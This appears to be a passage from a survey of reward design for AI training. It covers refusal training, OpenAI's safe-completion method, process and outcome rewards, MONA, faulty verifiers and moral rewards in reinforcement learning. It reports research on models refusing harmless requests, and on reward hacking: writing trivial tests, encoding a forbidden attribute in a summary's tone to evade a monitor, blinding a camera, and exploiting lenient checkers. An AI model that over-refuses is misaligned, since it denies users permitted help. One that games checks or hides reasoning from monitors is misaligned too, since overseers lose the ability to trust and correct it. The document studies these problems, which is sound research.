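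A weakness of the method is that a model could give the approved answer in conversation without that answer influencing how it plays. The comparison would still help someone choose a remedy. If the model gives the wrong answer when asked, better instructions or better knowledge of what users expect might be enough. If it gives the right answer and uses the engine anyway, further explanation from the user won't help, and the remedy has to come from training.

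## Rewarding types of act, approved steps or results

If a model knows that the user would object to a shortcut and takes it anyway, the developer has to change what training rewards. Developers can reward a type of act (such as refusing), each step that an overseer approves, or the final result. They have tried all three with language models, and each can fail in a different way.

### Refusal as a stand-in for harm avoided

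In the usual form of refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and train the model to reproduce these pairings. The objective labels each reply "refused" or "complied", but developers want the model to avoid helping anyone cause harm. The labels match that goal well when someone openly asks how to blow up a house, but less well when the wording of a request is a poor guide to the effects of answering it.

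The check for a refusal can be very crude. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A reply that apologized this way and then gave full instructions would therefore pass as safe.

Their experiments show how the label spreads to harmless requests. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of harmful training prompts. For example, a prompt about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71% when harmless examples were given most of the weight in training.

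Adding more harmless examples of a general kind didn't stop the model from refusing harmless requests. With about 22,000 of them in training, it still refused 96% of the school mathematics problems in one test set. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful ones, refusals of the mathematics problems fell to 1%. Apparently, the training data had to include the same wording with and without the harm. However, the model then complied with 8% of harmful requests in another test, up from 1.4%.

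Stock apologies in training data seem to be part of the reason models refuse harmless questions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a training set into a stock opening apology and an explanation of why the request was dangerous. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts answered only 39% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to blow up a balloon. A version trained on the explanations alone answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% in one test and rose from 2% to 6% in another. When the explanations named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, instead of calling it "this kind of behavior", the share of harmless questions answered rose to 80%.

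In one variation, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, and the share fell from 71% to 44%. The phrase presumably marked the safety examples just as the apology had, even though it has nothing to do with danger. In another, they added the refusal sentence only to training examples that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% rather than 88% of harmless questions about shooting, such as where to take a good photograph. Its answers to most other groups of questions hardly changed.

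Research on the internal states of these models also distinguishes the act of refusing from the harmfulness of the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that a model's internal state at the end of the user's instruction reflects whether the instruction is harmful. Its state a few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, reflects whether the model will refuse. Deleting those markers cut one Llama 3 model's refusals of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%, although the instructions were just as harmful, so refusal depended partly on the format of the conversation. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews other evidence that single alarming words can trigger refusals of safe prompts.

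The opposite error, helping with something harmful, can have the same source. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, built 600 requests in which a background sentence sets the tone and a separate question determines what the answer could be used for. This let them combine alarming wording with harmless questions, and mild wording with harmful ones. They tested 12 open models, including these:

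| Model | Complied with harmful requests in mild wording | Refused harmless requests in alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 17.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18.1% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 68.6% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8% | 8.7% |

No model did well on both harmless and harmful requests. Those that refused few harmless requests helped with most of the harmful ones, which suggests that the models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they recognise harm. Wu and colleagues argue that training for reasoning worsens performance, mainly by causing needless refusals. The two Qwen3 models fit this, but four of the six reasoning models they tested refused fewer than 10% of the harmless requests, and nearly all of those four models' failures were in helping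 with harmful ones.

Many requests have both good and bad uses, and neither label is right for these. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks material from a distance, both asking for the same information. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, fully answered the neutral version and flatly refused the blunter one. When a model has to guess the user's intention, anyone who sounds professional can persuade it to answer, and it refuses professionals who don't sound that way.

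### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI addressed this by judging the model's reply instead of the user's request. Yuan and colleagues at the company call the method safe-completion training and used it for GPT-5. It builds on an earlier OpenAI method that taught o1 and o3 to reason about a written policy before answering.

In the supervised stage, every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, with a written policy for what a reply may contain. Developers add the policy to the prompt and ask a reasoning model to consult it and choose one of three responses:

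- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, meaning general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it;
- a refusal with a short reason and useful alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part.

A judge model removes unsafe examples. The developers then train the new model on the original prompt and the recorded reasoning and answer, but leave out the policy text, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy by itself.

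In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models read the prompt and the final reply. One gives a safety score $s$, which is 1 for full compliance with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something between for borderline cases. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying aims in another way. The reward is the product:

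$$r=h\cdot s$$

Some invented scores for a request with good and bad uses show how this works:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full technical answer | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General guidance with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Refusing no longer earns any reward in itself, so the flat refusal scores as badly as the dangerous answer. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while keeping strictly to the policy, but the last row shows that enough extra helpfulness can make up for a minor violation when the reward is a product. The self-driving taxi's weighted-sum reward had the same problem with punctuality and safety.

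OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illicit behaviour from whether a prompt seeks advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. A model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, for example, but not a usable procedure. It should still refuse to give even general information to someone who has announced a plan to hurt people.

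### Results from controlled tests and from GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, changing only the safety training, and compared them. Their second comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so it is weaker evidence about the method. Both comparisons used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each, and a reasoning model graded the replies.

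In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies safer when the prompt's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the intent was clearly benign or clearly malicious. Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts of unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones.

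The rise in helpfulness partly follows from the scale. By definition, a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a model trained to add advice was bound to do better. The human evaluation is more informative because the reviewers used their own judgement and never saw OpenAI's policy. Between three and five people compared each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

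| | Rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also became milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader put 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies in the two most harmful of four classes, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled test, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. But it gave slightly more unsafe replies than the other model to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor.

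### Better refusals and the trouble with general answers

Later work tries to keep a clear refusal and improve what comes after it. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this without further training by adding two directions to a model's internal state as it writes. One direction separates harmful prompts that the model refuses from those it answers. The other separates refusals with an explanation and a safe suggestion from bare refusals. The first is strong at the start of a reply and fades, while the second grows.

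With this method, the share of harmful prompts to which Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. But among replies that offered an alternative, the share with an unsafe one also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because many more replies now offered an alternative, the share of all replies with an unsafe one rose from about 2% to 13%. A bare refusal avoids this risk because it offers no alternative. Qwen2.5-7B already offered safe alternatives to most harmful prompts, and the method did not increase that share.

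Safe completions depend on the idea that general information is safer than detailed instructions. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested this idea with 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. When 20 models answered the ambiguous prompts, the grader judged 58% of the high-level answers and 52% of the direct ones unsafe. An answer that left out the procedure could still reveal how something works or where its weak points are.

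These rates suggest that "high-level" is another surface description that an answer can fit without avoiding harm. They don't prove that generality makes an answer more dangerous, because models may have chosen general answers for the riskier prompts. Replies that first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task were unsafe only 19% of the time.

Small changes in wording still affected whether models answered safely. On average, a model answered all five versions of an ambiguous prompt safely in 53% of the sets, all five unsafely in 21%, and gave a mixture in the rest. Uppaal and colleagues also returned to prompts that had produced unsafe replies and asked each model, without showing it the earlier reply, whether to answer freely, answer with limits or refuse. GPT-5.4 often identified the prompt as needing limits, even though it had given unsafe detail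 in its earlier reply. Other models more often failed to identify any risk. As with the chess prompt, clearer instructions might help those other models, while GPT-5.4 seems to need different training.

All these figures depend on a grader that reads text. *OpenSafeIntent* used GPT-5.4 to write the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the replies, and it also tested both models. Human annotators confirmed that nearly all the prompts had the intended meaning, which is easier to judge than whether a reply would help someone do harm.

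The same difficulty affects training, because OpenAI's test of whether a reply materially lowers the barrier to harm depends on facts outside the reply. These include what the user already knows, what a web search would turn up, and what other replies the user has collected. Someone could ask for a dangerous procedure in pieces and end up with the whole procedure, even though the grader correctly gave each reply a high safety score.

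### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

For mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a result without having to judge its effects on the world. An outcome-based reward looks only at the end. A process-based reward looks at the reasoning as well. For a solution with $T$ steps, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two in essentially this way:

$$R_{\text{outcome}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the checker accepts the answer}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{process}}=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T$$

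Here $r_t$ is the score for step $t$, given the problem and the reasoning so far. If a twenty-step solution goes wrong at step 12, the outcome-based reward is 0 and doesn't show where the mistake was. A process-based reward can credit the first eleven steps, but a person, or more often a trained model, has to judge every step. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such a model can be biased and gamed in ways that a sound answer checker can't.

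This comparison goes back to work on mathematics problems. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues proposed giving feedback on each step. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* with a large set of step-by-step judgements, and reported that this feedback improved reasoning. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much, but researchers still disagree about what to reward.

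Recent results give some support to checking the steps. *PRIME* (2026) compared a reward for correct answers alone with one that also checked whether the reasoning was valid. The second reward raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 37.1% to 41.7%, and its score on a hard mathematics competition from 21.0% to 29.6%. *PRIME* attributes the difference to lucky guesses, which an answer-only reward reinforces as strongly as sound reasoning.

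That explanation may not account for the whole gain. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that invalid reasoning very rarely led to right answers in a standard mathematics test, because there are too many possible answers to reach the right one by chance. It often did when a model only had to pick the better of two responses and explain its choice, since guessing is right half the time. Checking the reasoning should therefore help more on tasks where it is easier to be right by accident. In mathematics, more of the gain may come from the extra information about where a solution went wrong.

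The typical failure of judging steps is to reward fluent but wrong reasoning. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the step scores according to whether the final answer was correct, which removes the undeserved credit that wrong solutions tend to receive. The paper concludes that step scores work best for comparing solutions, subject to the final result. That seems right for problems with a reliable answer key, but it is much less reassuring when the result itself can be faked.

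### MONA: approval without later results

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward the agent obtained by weakening a later check. Adding scores for each step doesn't remove this credit. The combined reward encourages the agent to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, however the agent gets that score.

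Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed to cut the connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. At step $i$, ordinary training and MONA favour these actions:

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \arg\max_a\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

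Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The objective no longer includes a sum over future rewards. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues show that the agent then has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not its later ones.

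In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, and this score had ten times the weight of the score for the tests.

Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both get 0.9 for correctness, and the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. In ordinary training, thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 and easy tests earn 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so training favours easy tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, both earn 0.09, so easy tests have no advantage.

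The results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. Both methods used the same scores, which ignored coverage, so MONA did not reward thorough tests either. The model apparently kept writing reasonable tests under MONA because training gave it no incentive to stop.

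In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model had conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. When two applications differed only in nationality, it wrote a more doubtful summary for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

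To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the application. The score of the model with ordinary training fell sharply, while the MONA model's didn't change. MONA had reached about the best score possible without using nationality. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model with ordinary training still hid the information. Its behaviour therefore came mostly from the reward for the final decision, and the monitor's score had little effect.

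In the last experiment, a small grid game, the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when a block falls in. The agent earns 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 points for each move, so if it first hides the hole from the camera, it can push in two blocks and earn nearly twice as much. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended.

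### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA requires the overseer to predict which steps will be useful, rather than to detect bad behaviour. If the overseer's estimates were perfect, the agent would learn the best possible policy. If they reflect how well a particular expert would do from each situation, the agent does at least as well as that expert, because it can still choose the best action at every step. Beyond that, the agent is limited by what the overseer can recognise. An overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's Move 37. Some noise in the estimates is tolerable. In the grid game, agents with fairly poor guidance could still do the task properly if they were trained on rewards from a few more steps ahead, though including rewards from too far ahead brought back the camera trick.

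Trying an action to see what happens can improve the estimates, but it can also undo the protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model soon learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone again, because the copy responded to that signal. A prediction market could also cause this problem, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible without using its actual results.

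In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace the ideal overseer in the grid game with a trained one. In Heath's reanalysis of the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with ideal approval led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With the best of the trained overseers, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may just have needed more training. The short training may also explain the absence of cheating, since an agent that can barely push one block into the hole is unlikely to have learned the trick with the camera.

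MONA also does nothing to prevent bad behaviour within a single step. In the programming task, the model could read the expected outputs in its tests and write a program that returned them. A chatbot can flatter its user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which could severely limit very capable systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, also from Google DeepMind, adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval, though it would have much less scope for gaming.

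In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that developers didn't yet need MONA and should rely on monitoring and on correcting the reward whenever they caught a problem. They warned against including the monitor's verdict in an ordinary reward, because a capable agent may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the unwanted behaviour, as in the loan experiment. They saw MONA as a method for cases where developers can't tolerate even a few hidden failures and can accept a less capable system.

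### Verifiable rewards and their checkers

Most training for reasoning still rewards results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits verifiable rewards with driving the recent progress of reasoning models. These rewards are inexpensive, work at any scale, and don't require an overseer to understand the solution. A model can therefore learn effective solutions that people wouldn't expect, like AlphaGo's Move 37, provided the checker accepts only what the developer wanted.

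Checkers often accept wrong answers as well as correct ones. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined realistic bugs in programs that check mathematics, code and commands to software tools. The bugs made the checkers accept whole groups of wrong answers, and even fairly simple search methods found these answers and earned high rewards. The paper recommends fuzzing a checker before training (feeding it many odd inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts) and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter version.

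*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the damage that faulty checkers do during training. It used tasks where coded rules could determine exactly whether each run was right. The team made seven checkers, each with one defect, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each while the exact checker scored every run in the background. Training with one over-lenient checker produced a lower true reward than training with the exact checker in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most. The model exploited a lenient checker of a different design even more.

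Exact rewards that covered only the outcome stopped being useful within a few training steps, because nearly every attempt got the same score and the model had little to learn from. The exact checker could also score the process, but only because the rules for each step were already in code, which is true of few tasks.

Outside such tasks, the checker is usually another model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, describes a "reliability cliff", a sharp drop in agreement with the truth as soon as a program can no longer verify the result. A developer who wants to reward a good research report or sound advice therefore has to judge text even when scoring only the result, and a fluent but wrong answer can mislead the checker just as a fluent but wrong step can.

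## Moral rules, consequences and reasons as parts of a reward

A program can't look up whether an act was right the way it can check a mathematics answer against a key, so a developer who wants to train an agent to behave morally has to choose something a program can compute as a stand-in for the moral requirement. Researchers have mostly borrowed from moral theories, rewarding agents for keeping a rule or for producing good results. They usually start with small games, where the effect of every move on everyone involved is already known.

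### One decision scored in different ways

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate.

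Suppose an agent's partner cooperated in the last round and is about to do so again. A designer who thinks it would be wrong to exploit the partner could subtract 5 points for defecting against someone who has just cooperated, reward the agent for both players' points, or forbid the move:

| What training counts | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own points | 3 | 4 |
| Its own points, minus 5 for breaking the rule | 3 | −1 |
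| Both players' points | 6 | 5 |
| Its own points, under a hard constraint | 3 | Not available |

All three methods produce cooperation here, but they can lead to different choices if the payoffs change. If exploiting the partner earned 10 points instead of 4, the agent with the penalty would defect, because 10 − 5 is more than 3. The agent that counts both players' points would also defect, because 10 + 1 is more than 6. Only the agent with the constraint would still cooperate. But if defecting gave both players 5 points, the constraint and the penalty would each prevent a choice that was better for both.

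With a penalty, an agent can still break a rule when the reward for doing so is larger, so the designer has to guess in advance how large the penalty must be. A constraint avoids this guess by keeping the rule separate from the reward. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) describe a home-care robot rewarded for quickly reminding someone to take their medication, helping them shower and making breakfast. Its constraints are that breakfast usually follows the shower, that medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over coffee. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraints, though it may find one that is only better than similar policies.

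Even this constraint involves a reward, because in the logic that Makarova and Abbas use, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally. Each duty therefore corresponds to the maximum of a second, unstated reward. The practical advantage is that the designer doesn't have to write that reward down.

### Agents trained on moral rewards

For *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained simple agents in the prisoner's dilemma above and two other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, both players do very badly if neither volunteers. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best together, but each may hunt a hare alone for fear that the other won't cooperate. The agents saw only the previous pair of moves and learned over 10,000 rounds. The team repeated each pairing 100 times.

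A selfish agent received its own points as its reward. The others received one of these:

- The utilitarian agent received the sum of both players' points.
- The rule-based agent lost 5 for defecting against a player who had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received 0.
- The kindness agent received 5 whenever it cooperated.
- The equality agent received a score for how evenly the round's points were divided:

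$$r=1-\frac{\lvert p-q\rvert}{p+q}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two players' points. A fifth moral agent received an even mixture of the equality and kindness rewards.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, rule-based, kindness and mixed agents learned never to defect, so they always cooperated with one another, and the selfish agent exploited them every time. In the volunteer's dilemma, where a selfish player also has reason to avoid mutual defection, these agents were exploited in 56–57% of runs.

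For the utilitarian agent, this follows from the reward. The two players' payoffs total 1 + 4 = 5 when it is exploited but only 2 + 2 = 4 when it defects in return, so it earns more by letting itself be exploited. The rule-based agent's submission is harder to explain. Its rule permits defecting against a defector, and both moves then earn 0. Since the reward didn't favour continued cooperation, the agent's behaviour presumably came from a detail of the program, such as how it broke ties.

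The equality agent shows how a reasonable-sounding formula can fail to produce the intended outcome. Mutual defection divides the points as evenly as mutual cooperation, so both earn the maximum reward of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, two equality agents ended in mutual defection in half of the runs. Across the three games, the equality agent produced less equality than the other moral agents, although longer training slowly led it to cooperate.

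Cooperating raises the combined score in all three games, whatever the other player does, so rewards based on rules and rewards based on consequences favour nearly the same behaviour. These games therefore can't show which kind of reward is better. A fair comparison needs a game in which cooperating lowers the combined score.

### The same rewards in a language model

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) included such a game when it applied these rewards to Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters. The model was given a table of points for a prisoner's dilemma and the previous moves, and had to answer "action1" or "action2". The prompt didn't name the game or mention cooperation. During the main training, the model played against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move.

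The model learned to defect when the reward was its own points. The rule-based reward almost completely stopped it from defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and the utilitarian reward taught it to cooperate. Training the model for 500 rounds on the selfish reward and then 500 on a moral reward also made it more cooperative, though during training it cooperated less than a model given a moral reward from the start.

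The team then tested the models on other games, with new labels for the actions. The rule-based model nearly always followed its rule, and usually defected after the other player had defected, as the rule allows. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the points, even in the game where the highest total required defecting. It had been rewarded for a good result but had learned a type of act, cooperation, because cooperating had always produced the good result in training.

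Part of what the models learned may have been even more superficial and tied to the labels "action1" and "action2" themselves. When the team swapped the labels' meanings at test time, the models behaved differently, although the table of points showed which action was which. The models also carried some of their habits over to unrelated prompts that used the same labels but had no table.

Training on consequences can generalise better than training on rules. *MoralReason* (2025) describes training a language model on written moral dilemmas. Training towards utilitarian answers raised a score for agreement with that theory on new cases to 0.964, while training towards duty-based answers raised the corresponding score only to 0.657. The structure of the situation also matters for models without such training. According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every model tested cooperated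 less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a game about contributing to a common fund, so good conduct in one game is weak evidence of good conduct in another.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues published an attempt to teach an agent ethical values using the video game Pac-Man. In the ordinary game, the agent gained 10 points for eating a dot, 500 for clearing all the dots and 200 for eating a "scared" ghost, and lost 500 for running into any other ghost. From demonstrations in which Pac-Man ate no ghosts, the researchers inferred a second reward, in which eating ghosts had a weight of about −0.97, the largest weight in magnitude.

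The researchers trained one policy on each reward. A third component chose which policy to follow at each moment, and a setting controlled the balance between them. At one end of its range, Pac-Man left the ghosts alone, and at the other it scored more points.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what justifies calling this behaviour ethical. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" in domains including law, self-interest and morality. An act can be right by the standards of one domain and wrong by those of another, so calling an agent moral requires a moral standard. The reward inferred from the demonstrations mixes ordinary game objectives with the intended moral penalty. They conclude that this reward represents neither morality nor self-interest, and that there is no principled basis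 for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

The size of a penalty doesn't show whether a rule is moral. The original game took away 500 points for colliding with an unscared ghost, and nobody thinks Pac-Man acts morally by avoiding one. If the demonstrators had left ghosts alone out of superstition, the agent would have inferred the same weight. Leaving ghosts alone would be a moral matter if, for instance, ghosts could suffer, but the reward doesn't include whether they can.

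Knoks and Slavkovik would find it easier to apply moral terms if the agent had a separate reward for morality. A separate reward would at least show which standard the designer meant. But anyone can label a reward "moral", and another of their examples shows that the label guarantees little.

### "Cake or Death"

In 2016, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman described an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can bake, kill, or first ask a companion which is right. The correct act earns 1 if baking is ethical and 3 if killing is. Suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely, that the wrong act earns nothing and that asking is free. The expected rewards are then:

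$$\text{bake: } \tfrac12\cdot 1=0.5\qquad \text{kill: } \tfrac12\cdot 3=1.5\qquad \text{ask, then act: } \tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 3=2$$

Asking turns out to be the best option, and Abel, MacGlashan and Littman call it the sensible policy. They offer the case as support for using reinforcement learning to study ethical decisions.

Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that the example has a clear moral standard, a single "true" ethical utility function that the agent is trying to discover. But if that function is the moral standard, killing three people is the morally best act in one of the two situations. They also argue that the agent's policy is sensible because it maximises expected reward, but that whether the policy is morally right is a separate question.

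That last criticism seems a little harsh. An agent that is unsure what morality requires can hardly do better than ask someone who knows, and many people would call that responsible. The stronger worry is how much the agent's decision depends on the numbers. On the same assumptions, it would kill three people without asking if the penalty for asking were more than 0.5. The calculation doesn't require a much better justification for killing than for baking unless the designer builds that in.

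### Good by degrees, and right or wrong

Knoks and Slavkovik mainly argue that a single reward fits some moral concepts better than others. Goodness comes in degrees, and some acts are neither good nor bad. Numbers represent this naturally, with positive rewards for good acts, negative ones for bad acts and 0 for neutral ones. Rightness, as they understand it, has no degrees and no neutral middle. A reward of −3 may mean that an act is bad, but it doesn't by itself make the act wrong.

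They suggest that the most natural way to judge an agent's acts right or wrong is by the optimal policy. By the reward's standard, an act is right if it belongs to the policy with the highest expected return. This allows a locally bad act to be right as part of a good plan. An awkward consequence is that a robot that takes a slightly slower route than necessary departs from the optimal policy, as does one that runs someone over. To call the second act wrong and the first merely imperfect, the designer needs a distinction that the reward doesn't provide.

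Another difficulty is that separate reasons can't be recovered from a single number. Knoks and Slavkovik use the case of someone who promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child on the way. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still matters, which is why the rescuer owes the friend an apology. If the rescue counts as 100 and the broken promise as -1, an agent with a single reward receives 99. It would receive the same reward if there had been no promise and the rescue had counted as 99, so the total doesn't explain the apology.

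Even a reward that ranks every policy correctly would leave out why one policy is better than another, so this objection is separate from the theorems about which rankings a reward can express. An agent that has only the total reward can explain an act only by saying that it maximised the reward, which isn't enough to explain it.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give an agent a separate reward for each value and rank the values, so that it maximises the reward for the most important value first and then the others in order. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to the other two designs because it keeps moral considerations distinct. However, the ranking is fixed, while most philosophers think it should depend on the case. For example, a child's welfare outweighs a promise to attend a dinner when the child is drowning, but the promise might outweigh a small benefit to the child.

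### Reasons instead of totals

Survey evidence supports the view that context changes how ordinary people judge an act. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 101 people to blame, support or remain neutral about acts in 300 short scenarios. The scenarios covered six types of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying for one's own benefit. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him.

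Morlat and colleagues built a system that sorts scenarios by the pattern of these judgments and then learns which features, such as an armed attacker, go with each pattern. It predicted the most common judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. The language models are a weak baseline, since guessing among the three possible answers would do roughly as well. Still, a fixed penalty for "shooting someone" would miss much of what these people cared about, which is a form of Anscombe's objection about relevant descriptions.

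Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, builds the relevant facts into the agent. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and the robot could knock them into the water. Others fall in by themselves and drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot has a module that turns such facts into obligations by means of default rules, which hold unless a more important rule conflicts with them:

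$$\delta_1: D\rightarrow\varphi_R\qquad\qquad \delta_2: B\rightarrow\varphi_C$$

$D$ means that someone is in the water, and $\varphi_R$ is the obligation to rescue them. $B$ means that someone is on the bridge, and $\varphi_C$ is the obligation not to push them off. When the robot can't meet both obligations, it follows the rule with the higher priority.

The robot still needs a definition of "rescue" in terms of the moves it can make, such as one step north. Dargasz therefore identifies an obligation with sequences of these basic actions. Many routes could count as the same rescue, and no single step is a rescue by itself.

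The two obligations also need different methods. A program called a shield can enforce the prohibition by blocking any move that would push someone off the bridge. Blocking moves can't rescue anyone from the water, so the robot has to learn the rescue as a task with its own reward. Writing a good reward is still a problem, but only for a narrow task that is easy to test.

A moral judge, who might be a group of people affected by the robot, corrects the robot's reasoning. If the robot passes a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds the missing rule. It can also learn which rules take priority in this way. This design makes mistakes easier to find than a single reward would, because people can see whether the robot missed a fact, lacked a rule or ranked two rules badly.

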